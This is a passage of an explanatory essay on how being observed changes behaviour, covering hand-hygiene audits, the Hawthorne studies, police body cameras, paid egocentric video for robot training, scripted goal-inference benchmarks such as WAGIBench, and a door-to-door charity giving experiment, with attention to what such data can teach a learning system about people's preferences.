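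The open and secret observers may also have measured different things. After touching a patient's surroundings, staff cleaned their hands 22% of the time under open observation and 47% under secret observation. Being watched by an infection-control officer is unlikely to have halved the rate. More likely, the observers saw different staff or applied the rules differently, so the similar totals are weak evidence that observation had no effect.

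The table converts several results to the log-odds scale. The figures for Cheng, Eckmanns and Kohli come from earlier studies that Hagel and colleagues cite:

| Study | Unobserved or secretly observed | Openly observed | Added to log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zand and colleagues | 60% | 58% | −0.1 |
| Kohli, units with low rates | 40% | 47% | +0.3 |
| Eckmanns | 29% | 45% | +0.7 |
| Rahe and colleagues | 53% | 70% | +0.7 |
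| Hagel and colleagues (estimated) | 18% | 45% | +1.3 |
| Kohli, units with high rates | 79% | 98% | +2.6 |
| Cheng | 32% | 89% | +2.8 |

A learner that subtracted 1.3 everywhere would be roughly right about Jena, but would judge staff in Kohli's low-rate units to be much more careless than they are.

*Hand hygiene compliance rates* compared human audits with an automated count on a surgical ward, in a hospital that had to report its rates. The audits gave rates 31 to 32 percentage points higher. The auditors saw an average of 255 hand-hygiene opportunities per quarter, and the automated system recorded 147,308. More audits wouldn't have closed the gap, because staff would still have known they were being watched.

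### The factory that gave the effect its name

The original Hawthorne studies are much weaker evidence that people change their behaviour when observed than these hospital records are. From 1924 to 1927, engineers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled telephone parts. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers responded to the attention.

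Most experts thought the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments were lost, and nobody had properly analysed them. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and concluded in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant* (2009) that the famous effect of lighting changes on output was fictional. The engineers always changed the lighting on a Sunday, when the factory was closed. Output did rise the next day, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting had not changed, because Saturday output was always very low.

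Levitt and List did find some weaker signs of an effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments, but this difference disappeared when they compared days within the same room and month. Workers also responded slightly more to artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight.

Later research is mixed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies designed to measure how taking part in research changes behaviour. Twelve found at least some significant evidence of an effect. In the eight studies that tested it, being observed or knowing that one was being studied raised the odds of the behaviour by a factor of 1.21 on average (0.2 on the log-odds scale), a much smaller effect than in most of the hospital comparisons above.

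McCambridge and colleagues conclude that taking part in research affects behaviour, but that little is certain about when, how or by how much. They doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect and call for new concepts to replace it. The average of 1.21 shouldn't serve as a default correction either, because it combines studies of quite different things.

### Police cameras and pictures of eyes

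Body cameras seem likely to have a large effect on how police officers behave, because the footage can end a career. In a 2012 trial in Rialto, California, shifts with cameras had half as many incidents of force as shifts without them, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*.

A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no such drop. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months. Officers assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 in the other group. The best estimate was that cameras increased uses of force by 74 per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about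 100 to an increase of about 240. The trial found no significant effect on complaints or any other outcome.

Perhaps the officers and the public got used to the cameras or never paid them much attention. Officers without cameras may also have changed their behaviour, since about a third of calls involved officers from both groups, but uses of force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived. Yokum and colleagues also considered whether bystanders' phones and security cameras had already had any effect that cameras can have. They checked incidents at night, when there are fewer other cameras, and again found no effect.

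Officers reported their own uses of force, so if cameras made them both use less force and report it more fully, the two changes could cancel out in the data. Yokum and colleagues think this is implausible. There is also a simpler reason to expect officers to change their behaviour less when watched than hospital staff do. An officer who believes that force is justified has no reason to hide it from a viewer, whereas a nurse who skips the hand rub knows the auditor will record it.

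Pictures of eyes are an even weaker form of observation, since nobody is watching. Early studies suggested they make people more generous. According to the British Psychological Society, Northover and colleagues combined 26 experiments with 2,700 participants and found no effect on how much people gave. A second analysis found no effect on whether people gave anything. Northover says these analyses justify scepticism but don't settle the question.

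Defenders reply that the setting matters. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle points out that the negative analysis covered only certain kinds of experiment and so left out his own field study. The effect might be fragile in laboratory games but real elsewhere, and only replications in the right settings can test this. Pictures of eyes may also work better against bad behaviour. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior* combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found a reduction of 35%. A later analysis of many kinds of behaviour found a small average effect, about 0.23 in log odds.

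*No effect of ‘watching eyes’* describes an experiment that also included real observation. In it, 355 people decided how much money to give to somebody else. Those who decided in public felt more observed but gave no more than the others. So people can notice an audience without changing what they do, which fits the small or absent effects on risk-taking in some of the experiments described earlier.

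### Families, and getting used to the camera

Parents playing with a small child are more like the nurse, because they have a good idea of what an observer would like to see and can easily do more of it.

In a 1975 experiment, Zegiob, Arnold and Forehand observed twelve mothers playing with their children, sometimes with the mothers' knowledge and sometimes without. When the mothers knew, they played more, spoke more positively and did more to organise the child's activities. Graves and Glick reported in 1978 that mothers talked to their toddlers about twice as much when they believed a camera was recording. Both studies were small and took place in rooms the researchers had set up, so they don't show how much parents change at home.

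Home recordings also suggest a large difference, but its cause is less clear. *Day by Day, Hour by Hour* (Bergelson, Amatuni and colleagues, 2019) compared hour-long videos of 44 infants with audio recordings of whole days in the same families. The audio covered about ten times as much waking time but contained only two to four times as many nouns, so nouns were 2.5 to 5 times as frequent in the videos.

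Parents knew about both recorders, so this isn't a comparison with private life. Families may also have scheduled the video for a time when the baby was awake and somebody was free to play. The busiest hours of audio were similar to the videos in many ways, which suggests that much of the difference came from timing. If so, a learner would need to correct for selection by weighting the hours of the day properly instead of subtracting an effect of the camera.

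People often say they forget about a camera after a while. In *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 studies with 2,586 participants. In the studies they could combine, 48% of people noticed the camera, 19% had concerns about it and 15% said it had changed their behaviour. Six studies reported that people became more comfortable with the camera, or reacted to it less, over time.

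Suppose 15% of people scrub the pan 73% of the time on camera, and everyone else still scrubs it 27% of the time. The average is then 34%, and a learner that did not account for the camera would estimate a taste of −0.7, fairly close to the true −1. For most purposes this would be a minor error.

But the 15% figure comes from people's own reports, and the results of the underlying studies vary widely. Someone who tidied up before the camera arrived may not think of the tidying as a reaction to being filmed. The review's evidence about getting used to cameras was also all subjective. The few studies with objective measures gave mixed results, including two on hand hygiene that contradicted each other.

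The hospital studies suggest that people don't get used to being observed just because it happens repeatedly. Infection-control staff had regularly audited the Jena unit since 2012, yet the unit's workers still reacted strongly to the student more than a year later. Each visit from an auditor reminds people that they are being watched, while a camera that runs all day gives no new reminder. Nobody can keep up a performance forever, so long continuous recordings probably contain more ordinary behaviour than short ones. The same could be true of footage from workers who film their chores, if they record for long enough.

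### When observation matters most

Being observed changes behaviour most when people know what the observer is checking and which behaviour will look good, as a nurse does with a hygiene auditor. Herath and colleagues warn that such tasks are at high risk of this effect, and that people who don't know a study's goal have less opportunity to perform for it.

The behaviour also has to be easy to change on the spot. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, and the dispenser is on the wall. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease as one influence on the effect, along with many opportunities for observation and a low initial rate of hand cleaning. The last is doubtful, because Kohli found a much larger effect in units that already had high rates, even though they had less room to improve. Perhaps staff there knew the rules better, or their managers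 cared more about the audit.

Finally, the observer must be able to connect the behaviour with a person. This would explain why staff in Jena responded more to a student than to a dispenser, and why the effect in Toronto was strongest in the nearest room. A cleaning video on a public channel meets all these conditions, while security camera footage that happens to show someone washing up meets few of them. The video's maker knows that viewers want to see a clean kitchen, can easily scrub for longer, and appears under their own name.

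### Does unobserved behaviour show what people want?

What a person does unobserved is a less convincing guide to their real goals in a hospital than in the pan example. Clinicians generally agree that they should clean their hands before touching a patient, and many lapses happen because they are tired or busy. If a nurse follows the rule 70% of the time when observed and 53% otherwise, the observed behaviour may be closer to what the nurse values.

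Economists who rely on *revealed preference*, an idea from Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, would disagree. They hold that choices show what people want better than words do, because choosing one thing means giving up another. Being tired or busy makes it harder to clean one's hands, and on this view somebody who then stops didn't value it enough to make the extra effort. Rahe and colleagues note that staff knew how to follow the rules and did so when somebody was recording them, so ignorance can't explain the lapses.

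The pattern of lapses strengthens this argument. Under secret observation in Iran, staff cleaned their hands 85.5% of the time after contact with body fluids, which protects the staff, but only 41.5% of the time before touching a patient, which protects the patient. Tiredness alone would presumably reduce both. The difference is 2.1 in log odds, slightly larger than the camera's effect on scrubbing. An uncomfortable but natural reading is that staff care less about patients' safety than they say, at least compared with their own.

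However, body fluids are also a strong reminder to wash, because they are visible and disgusting, unlike the bacteria on a clean-looking hand. When their hands look clean, the same staff might care just as much about the patient but think of the danger less often.

This reply leads to a second view, *reflective endorsement*, on which a person's values are the ones they would stand by after thinking clearly about them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wanting not to be moved by the desire for it. Someone who observed only the drug-taking would miss the addict's struggle against that desire. A nurse who skips the hand rub during an emergency, regrets it and asks for a dispenser nearer the bed is in a similar but milder position. For this nurse, an auditor may serve less as a judge than as a reminder to do what the nurse already wanted to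 do.

The weakness of this view is that endorsing a rule is easy. A nurse who says hand hygiene matters is often speaking to a manager or a researcher, and few people would tell either of them that it doesn't.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people weigh what they would get from an outcome and the satisfaction of expressing themselves honestly against the rewards and punishments others attach to what they say. When many people hide the same opinion, each sees only the others' apparent agreement, so a norm can survive with little private support. Communist rule in Eastern Europe survived this way until 1989, when its sudden collapse surprised even its opponents.

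If Kuran's account applies, observed behaviour and stated values can agree because the same pressure produces both. For example, some nurses might privately think that cleaning their hands after every contact with a bedside table is excessive, but they would still do it in front of the hygiene specialist and tick "very important" on a signed questionnaire. A learner that counted the behaviour and the answer as independent evidence would become too confident.

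Hospitals could test these views. Staff could wear a badge that buzzes when they approach a patient without clean hands, but keeps no record and alerts no one else. If hand-cleaning rose to the observed level, this would suggest that auditors mostly remind people to do something they already want to do. If it stayed at 53%, concern about the auditor's opinion would be the better explanation. An anonymous survey about each of the WHO's rules could show whether staff privately reject some of them. Staff may well support cleaning their hands before surgery, but much less so after touching a bedside table.

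A robot doesn't always need this dispute settled, because it can do the work itself. The private taste of −1 for scrubbing the pan combines the value of a cleaner pan with the effort of scrubbing it. Suppose the cleaner pan counts for +1 and the effort for −2. The person then usually just rinses the pan when alone, and is right to, but would be glad if a robot scrubbed it. A robot that copied the person's unobserved behaviour would usually leave the pan greasy to save effort the person no longer has to make.

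A hospital robot shouldn't skip half of its hand-cleaning because busy nurses do. To avoid this, it needs to distinguish what people want done from what they are willing to do themselves. Comparing observed and unobserved behaviour can't show that difference, since cleaning hands takes the same effort in both cases. Varying the effort would help, for example by moving the dispenser closer and counting how often people use it when nobody is watching.

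## Chores filmed to train robots, and recordings acted from a script

Robot companies now pay people to film themselves cooking, folding clothes and cleaning. Like nurses in front of a hygiene auditor, these workers have a good idea of what the person checking their footage wants to see. Many earn nothing for footage that fails the check.

The footage sold to train robots is *egocentric video*, which is filmed with a camera worn on the head or body and shows what the wearer sees and does. It avoids some of YouTube's problems because it shows dull chores that few people would upload, and popularity doesn't decide which clips survive. But the wearer still has an audience, which is the buyer of the footage.

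### Paid by the approved minute

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where men hand workers cameras and smart glasses. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons there for $90 a month. She had been told to wear a camera three times, and learned only from NPR's reporter that the video would train robots.

Elsewhere in Karur, the data company Objectways has made a floor look like a three-bedroom house. A woman films herself chopping onions in its fake kitchen. In another part of the company, young men hold robot-like claws and screw bottle lids off and on about 100 times. Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework, because most clients for such footage are in the United States and homes there contain different things. A robot that learned to grip steel plates, which are common in India, might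 break a ceramic one.

Other people film at home. Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who straps a smartphone to her head to film herself slicing mangoes and earns just over two dollars for an hour of video. Kirubakaran's wage for packing aprons works out at about 40 cents an hour. Someone on that wage would have to work about five hours to earn what an hour of video pays, which is a strong reason to care whether the video passes.

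*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the fullest account of how reviewers check footage. 易 tried a platform run by Mifeng, a company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot. Workers rent a camera, choose tasks and receive a base rate of 20 yuan (roughly $3) for each hour of video that reviewers approve. A daily bonus can raise this to 45 yuan for those who record enough. Reviewers cut footage if something blocks the lens, the movements don't meet the standard or the task is incomplete. 易 spent about 30 minutes on chores such as wiping a table, had a little over 20 minutes approved and earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so at the base rate the first hour or two of approved video only covers the rental.

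The buyer can also return footage after the platform has approved it, so a data company has its own reasons to reject anything doubtful.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that the Chinese industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect data for robots. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people, according to 易. The American robot maker Figure launched a similar platform in August 2026, and by October people in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million clips to it. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

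This footage seems to help robots. In November 2026 the chip company Nvidia released GR00T 2, a robot model that learned partly from more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video. 易 reports that across 72 tasks, robots got an average of 50% of the way through when the model had trained without this video and 70% when it had trained on all of it. The test measured how well robots carry out tasks they are given. A robot could improve at that without learning which tasks people want done or how well they want them done.

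### How approval changes a chore

To see what checking can do to a learner's estimate, take the person with the greasy pan again, who values scrubbing 1 unit less than rinsing. Suppose a platform approves 90% of scrubbing clips but only 30% of rinsing clips, because a quick rinse looks like an unfinished task. Suppose also that payment for an approved clip is worth 5 units to the person. (All three figures are invented.)

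Scrubbing raises the chance of payment by 60 percentage points, which is worth 3 units. The person now prefers scrubbing by 2 units and does it 88% of the time. The reviewers then reject most of the remaining rinses, so scrubbing makes up 96% of the approved clips. A learner that ignored the payment would estimate the person's taste for scrubbing at +3.1, when it is actually −1.

The same rule biased the data in two ways. It gave the person a reason to scrub, which added 3, and it removed clips of rinsing, which added another 1.1. The company could correct the second bias by keeping the rejected clips. To correct the first, it would have to pay for every minute of video, whatever it showed, and workers would have to believe that it would.

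Some factories film people doing their ordinary work. 易 describes a sewing-machine operator in a clothing factory who gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera while she does her usual job. She has less reason to change how she sews, and she wears the camera for long enough that she may stop thinking about it. But the factory already pays her to sew, so a learner that treated her sewing as evidence of what she enjoys would be wrong even without the camera.

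Workers like Kirubakaran, who don't know what the video is for, can't easily tailor their behaviour to suit a robot company, but they might think their employer is using the camera to check on them. Keeping people uninformed is also a bad way to get natural behaviour, because they can't agree to what nobody has explained to them. Astha Kapoor, who studies the effects of technology at India's Aapti Institute, told NPR that the practice is exploitation.

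Payment probably distorts some features of a chore much more than others. The most obvious distortion is in which chores people film, because that depends on what buyers order. The footage also contains no decisions to put a chore off, because somebody who leaves the pan until morning films nothing. Those decisions are some of the best evidence of how much a person values a clean pan compared with an evening on the sofa.

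How often an action appears in the footage also has little to do with how often people do it in daily life. Counting actions would wrongly suggest that the young men in Karur especially enjoy opening bottles. The mix of actions will also change with demand. Shao reports that customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles, and 易 expects prices for common household footage to fall as more people supply it.

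Tidiness and stopping times are just as doubtful as evidence of what a worker wants. A worker who might lose payment for an incomplete task will wipe the corners of the table. Hourly pay also gives workers a reason to keep wiping a clean table, especially on Mifeng's platform, where passing the first bonus threshold raises the rate from 20 to 40 yuan an hour. A progress reward could then teach a robot that clean tables need more wiping. Paying per finished task would encourage workers to hurry instead.

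Being filmed may have less effect on how people reach for things, hold them and order their steps. Reviewers have little reason to prefer one ordinary grip over another, and working for hours with an unfamiliar grip would slow people down. Similarly, staff in the German intensive care unit hardly changed how much disinfectant they used each time when observed. The materials also fix much of the order, since nobody can fold a shirt before taking it out of the basket.

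A head camera is also good at recording these features. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, that such video often shows hands and objects at close range, along with the order of actions and the changes they cause. It can't fully show forces. The sewing-machine operator feels with her fingers whether the cloth is aligned, which the video doesn't record. Instructions can also distort grip and reach. A person who has to keep both hands in view may hold a bowl unnaturally high, and somebody opening bottles with claws isn't using a human grip.

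These predictions are based on the incentives. Testing them would require comparing paid clips with footage of the same people doing chores when no payment depends on the result, for example by hiding a flat-rate week among the ordinary ones. Platforms could do this cheaply, and they already have the rejected footage.

### Filming whatever happens in the kitchen

Older research collections interfered less. A team led by Dima Damen released EPIC-KITCHENS in 2018 and later extended it to 100 hours of video from 37 people. The team asked participants to film everything they did in their own kitchens for several days, starting the camera just before they went in and stopping it only when they left. Nobody told them what to cook. The footage therefore includes waiting, searching for things and changes of plan, which a platform that pays by the approved minute has reason to cut.

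The team also asked participants to be alone in the kitchen. This removed flatmates who might have watched, although the camera remained. It also removed ordinary reasons for cooking, such as a child asking for food. A learner could learn fairly well how people cook when alone and still misjudge what they cook for their families.

Participants narrated their own videos afterwards. Damen's team chose this method so that the labels would reflect what people had intended. The narrations are better evidence of a goal than a stranger's guess, but they mostly describe small actions, such as opening a drawer, and people who explain themselves to researchers may give more presentable reasons than their real ones.

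Ego4D is much larger, with about 3,670 hours of video from 923 people in several countries. They wore cameras during mostly unscripted activities at home, at work and outdoors, and they could review their footage and remove parts of it. This protects their privacy and may also make them behave more naturally, since they can delete an embarrassing moment later. But they probably don't choose what to delete at random, so the remaining footage may be a more biased sample of what they did.

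That could be a good exchange, because researchers who know how much people deleted can put limits on the effect of deletion. Suppose a participant deletes a tenth of their evenings and scrubs the pan in 30% of the rest. The true rate of scrubbing is between 27%, if every deleted evening showed a rinse, and 37%, if every one showed scrubbing, so a learner can still conclude that the person usually rinses. Researchers can't calculate such limits for people who changed their behaviour in advance, because the evenings they would otherwise have had never happened.

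### Moving like the robot

Natural footage is harder to use for training robots. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoVerse* that collections such as Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS include tasks beyond current robots, lack precise records of hand positions, and contain unstructured activity that is hard to translate into robot actions. *EgoVerse* instead contains 1,362 hours of footage that 2,087 people recorded for robot learning, covering 1,965 tasks.

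University laboratories collected one part of the footage under shared instructions. The six main tasks include putting a cup on a saucer, folding a T-shirt in three, and repeatedly putting an object in a container and tipping it out for 40 seconds. Companies supplied the other part, which is far more varied. They told people to keep their hands visible, and reviewers kept only the segments in which people were busy handling things.

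A learner can't tell from the laboratory part whether people like their T-shirts folded in three, or would fold them at all. But participants given identical instructions differed in timing, hand movements and how they coordinated their two hands. This is some evidence that people keep much of their own way of moving when they are told what task to do.

Punamiya and colleagues then trained robots on mixtures of human and robot demonstrations in several laboratories. Adding human data generally helped, but adding more of it helped reliably only if the mixture included *aligned* data, in which people and robots did the same task in the same setting. Recording more people made the system better at handling demonstrators it hadn't seen, while recording in more scenes mattered most for working in new places.

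Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EGOWAM*, studied a stricter kind of alignment, in how people move. Someone picking up a cup tends to hold it from the side, while the robot in the study grips it from the front. *EGOWAM* compares two ways of learning from such demonstrations. In *behaviour cloning*, the robot learns to copy hand movements. A *world action model* learns the movements too, but during training it also has to predict how the scene will change.

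Their strongest evidence comes from the cup task. When people demonstrated it in their own way, behaviour cloning did worse than with robot demonstrations alone, because the robot tried to make human movements it couldn't carry out. The researchers then had a demonstrator copy the robot's grasp and keep their head at the height and angle of its camera. With these demonstrations, behaviour cloning did better than with robot data alone.

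Natural demonstrations of loading a grocery bag already helped, since people and the robot pick things up in similar ways. So the researchers had a demonstrator pick up the groceries oddly, with large head movements. Behaviour cloning did worse with these demonstrations than with robot data alone.

One world action model outperformed the robot-only baseline with all of these demonstrations. It predicted how points in the scene would move in three dimensions, after correcting for the wearer's head movement. A cup moves to the saucer in much the same way whoever carries it, so the model can learn from the cup's motion even when the hand is not a useful example.

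A model's success depends heavily on what it predicts. After training on about 20 hours of natural human video of the cup task, models that predicted three-dimensional motion or a summary of the image's content succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts in familiar settings. Models that predicted the pixels of a future image succeeded in 45% to 50%. Each success rate is based on 20 attempts, so a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The gap between the two groups is still fairly convincing, but not the small differences within each group.

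Imitating a gripper is a performance for the robot rather than natural behaviour, and in these results it made the footage more useful for behaviour cloning. As with the teachers who took detours over coloured tiles, the same performance can help one inference and harm another. The demonstrator's unusual grasp shows what the robot can do with a cup, but it would badly mislead a learner trying to infer how people like to hold one.

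But if robots can learn from the movement of objects, companies have less need to tell people how to move. Together with the *EgoVerse* results, this suggests collecting a small amount of carefully aligned footage to show robots how to act, and a large amount of ordinary footage to show what people choose to do and when they consider it done. Neither group tested this combination. Researchers chose the tasks even for the "natural" demonstrations in *EGOWAM*, so only the way people moved was natural.

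### Acting out somebody else's goal

In other recordings, people act out a goal that somebody else wrote. An early example is Charades, a 2016 collection of 9,848 videos, about 30 seconds each, from 267 people. Its makers wanted boring household activities, which are hard to find on YouTube because people prefer to upload interesting ones. So they paid online workers to write short scripts from lists of objects and actions, and paid others to perform the scripts at home.

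Charades filled a gap, and a model could learn from it what a person looks like taking a book from a shelf. But how often each action appeared depended on the lists and on the writers' ideas of home life. A script might have someone laugh at a book before putting it down, and the laugh would show only that the person was following the script.

Something-Something, from 2017, used captions instead of stories. Workers received a template such as "putting something on something", chose the objects themselves and filmed the action. For some templates they had to pretend, for instance to open something without opening it. The dataset included these cases so that a model would have to watch what happens to a jar's lid instead of guessing the action from seeing a hand and a jar.

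These clips are unusual material for a model learning to infer goals because the pretence is labelled as pretence. They could help test whether a model can detect that an action doesn't achieve its apparent purpose. A fake rescue is harder to recognise, since the kitten really does leave the pit. One label, "pretending or failing to wipe something off of something", also groups people who want a stain gone with people who may not care. A model trained on that label learns to treat the two alike, which is reasonable for recognising movements but wrong for inferring what anyone wants.

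### Naming the goal in WAGIBench

Charades and Something-Something mainly tested whether models could recognise actions. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench, which tests whether models can infer a goal. The benchmark is for smart glasses that would offer help before the wearer asks. If you stood over the recycling bin holding a foam cup, the glasses might offer to look up whether the cup can be recycled.

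Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, needed recordings in which the wearer's goal was known. Existing collections such as Ego4D didn't include the goals, so other groups had used language models to guess them. Veerabadran's team instead wrote 165 scripts before recording, each with a situation, instructions and a goal. The recycling script asks the participant to put one object in the bin, then choose a different kind of item and hold it in front of the bin. The goal is to look up whether the second item can be recycled.

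The 348 people who made the recordings wore camera glasses and earned $50 an hour. About six people performed each script, usually several times on different days. Three raters then judged how closely each recording followed the script, how realistic it was and its technical quality. They also marked the relevant part and noted details such as the item. The researchers kept a recording if at least two raters accepted it and the raters' notes agreed well enough.

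The participants recorded 264 hours of video, of which 155 passed the first quality review. Cutting everything off-script left 29 hours, or 11% of the original footage, in 3,477 clips averaging 30 seconds.

Video alone often isn't enough to identify the goal, so each clip comes with sound, the contents of apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of the person's earlier recordings. The app contents are fictional and were generated by language models to protect privacy. In one script, the calendar shows a trip that explains what the wearer wants to look up.

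People answered 584 multiple-choice questions to provide a baseline for the models. Each question had four possible goals, so guessing would score 25%. People chose correctly 97% of the time and the best model 91% when the wrong answers were very different from the right one. Those scores fell to 93% and 84% when the wrong answers were similar to it.

Models had a harder time when they had to state the goal in their own words. Another language model judged each answer, giving 1 for a very relevant goal, 0.5 for a borderline one and 0 for an irrelevant one. The table shows results for the whole benchmark:

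| Model | Multiple choice | Average score in own words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 72% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 78% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 88% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.55 |

The smallest model in the table picks the right goal from a list nearly three quarters of the time, but it rarely produces a relevant goal without one. The list makes the task much easier, and real glasses would not have one, so the right-hand column better shows how useful they would be. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

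The automatic judge seems adequate, because when it compared two answers it agreed with a human rater 76.8% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other (75.2%). So people often disagree about which of two goals suits a clip better. Nobody asked people to name the goals in their own words, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.55 and 1 comes from weak models and how much from clips that fit several goals.

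The human scores of 93% and 97% are probably a little high for the benchmark as a whole. The researchers limited the multiple-choice comparison to clips on which the raters had agreed almost perfectly, and left out clips that required app contents or earlier recordings.

### From acted goals to real ones

A model that scores well on WAGIBench can work out what a scriptwriter intended. The participant with the foam cup may not have cared whether it was recyclable. Their own goal was to make a recording that the raters would accept.

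Veerabadran and colleagues checked the scripted goals by measuring how well people could guess them. As with the animated robot that seemed to help the cheese, when viewers' guesses match the script, this shows that the performance was clear but not that the performer wanted anything in the script.

Clear performances are also an easier test for a model than ordinary life. A participant who must convey interest in an empty cereal box will look at it long enough to be noticed. At home, the same person might glance at the box while thinking about work and remember two days later that they need cereal. Cutting the video to the relevant half-minute makes the test easier still, because the model doesn't have to find it.

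Every clip contains a goal that the glasses could help with, and Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a system that decides when to act would need many examples of moments when it shouldn't. Suppose somebody wears the glasses for 16 hours and wants help in ten of those minutes. If the glasses detect nine of the ten and wrongly offer help in 5% of the other 950 minutes (both rates are invented), they would make about 57 offers. Only about 16% of those would be welcome, even if the glasses identified the goal correctly every time there was one.

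The benchmark's treatment of habits has a similar weakness. For 25 of the scripts, a model is supposed to use the person's earlier recordings, for instance to learn that they like to meditate in bed. But the script supplied that preference too, and the participant repeated it on another day because the researchers asked for repeats, so the model is learning a character's habits. The recordings may still reveal something about the performers where a script leaves a choice open, such as which item to recycle, though people probably choose whatever is nearest.

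A low score is still quite informative, because a model that can't recognise a goal when somebody acts it out clearly is unlikely to do better with a distracted person in a dim kitchen. A high score is weaker evidence. It shows that the model understands the objects, the speech and the usual reasons for an action, all of which are necessary for inferring real goals. It doesn't show how much accuracy would fall with people who aren't trying to be understood.

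Researchers could measure that fall with footage like the about 126 hours that WAGIBench cut after its first quality review for being off-script. Some of it presumably shows people setting up or waiting, but people also do things for their own reasons between takes. Participants could watch such moments soon afterwards and say what they had wanted, as the cooks in EPIC-KITCHENS narrated their own actions, though they would have to be allowed to answer "nothing in particular". Researchers could then test the same model on scripted and unscripted goals from the same person in the same room.

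## Door-to-door fundraising: separating private motives from social pressure

Someone who gives a charity collector $5 on the doorstep may care about the charity, or may just find it hard to say no. The gift looks the same either way, as does scrubbing a pan on camera, whatever the reason. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) separated the two motives without watching anyone in private. They told some households that a collector was coming, then recorded who opened the door and who avoided the visit.

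### Seeking the visit or avoiding it

Between April and October 2008, collectors called on 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago to raise money for either La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that most residents didn't know. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed, and collectors didn't knock if it was ticked.

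Somebody who enjoys giving to the hospital should be more likely to stay in after reading the flyer, because handing over money at the door is easier than posting a cheque. Somebody who would give only under pressure has reason to go out, ignore the bell or tick the box. So does somebody who would refuse, since saying no to a person's face is unpleasant.

The two motives therefore predict opposite effects:

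| Effect of the flyer | If people give only from altruism | If people give mainly under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | More often | Less often, especially with the box |
| Giving at the door | More often | Less often, especially with the box |
| Giving by post or online | Sometimes | Never |

This is what happened, after adjusting for the collector, day, hour and neighbourhood:

| Measure | No flyer | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and box |
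|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 40.9% | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | +0.2 | 0.0 |

People avoided the collectors, and did so much more when they could opt out by ticking a box on the flyer. About 12% of households ticked it when the collection was for the hospital, and 10% when it was for the research centre. The plain flyer, without the box, didn't reduce giving, which suggests that the people who stayed in to give roughly balanced those who avoided the collector. Adding the box cut giving by nearly a third, and almost all the lost gifts were small. Only one household in the whole experiment gave by post or online.

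The fall in giving is less certain than the fall in door opening. In the raw averages, households whose flyer had the box gave to the hospital slightly more often than those without a flyer (7.9% against 6.8%). The fall appears only after the adjustments, which are reasonable because the researchers didn't run every version on every day. Even with them, the fall for the hospital alone isn't statistically significant.

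### Putting a price on saying no

To measure the pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model of what a person gets from giving g dollars at the door:

$$U(g) = -g + a\log(\Gamma + g) - S \times \max(10 - g,\ 0)$$

The first term is the money the person gives up. In the second, a measures how much they care about the charity, and Γ controls how quickly the satisfaction of giving diminishes. The last term is social pressure, which is highest for someone who gives nothing, falls with every dollar given, and reaches zero at $10. The pressure from refusing is therefore 10 × S, but only for someone who has opened the door.

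A gift alone can't show how much of it comes from a and how much from S. The researchers estimated all the parameters together, but the logic works roughly in steps:

1. Households without a flyer show how often people open the door when they don't know who is coming, about 41% of the time.
2. The number of people who ticked the box, together with the number who still opened the door, indicates how many had noticed the flyer and remembered it. The estimate is 34%.
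3. A separate experiment shows how strongly door opening responds to money. Visitors asked 11,900 other households to complete a survey, and varied its length and the payment (nothing, $5 or $10). Among people who noticed a flyer, making the visit worth a dollar more raised the chance of opening the door by about 4 percentage points.
4. Gifts above $10 show how much people care about the charity, since the model assumes that nobody feels pressure to give that much.
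5. The pressure then has to explain why so many people avoided the visit, and why so many gifts were exactly $10.

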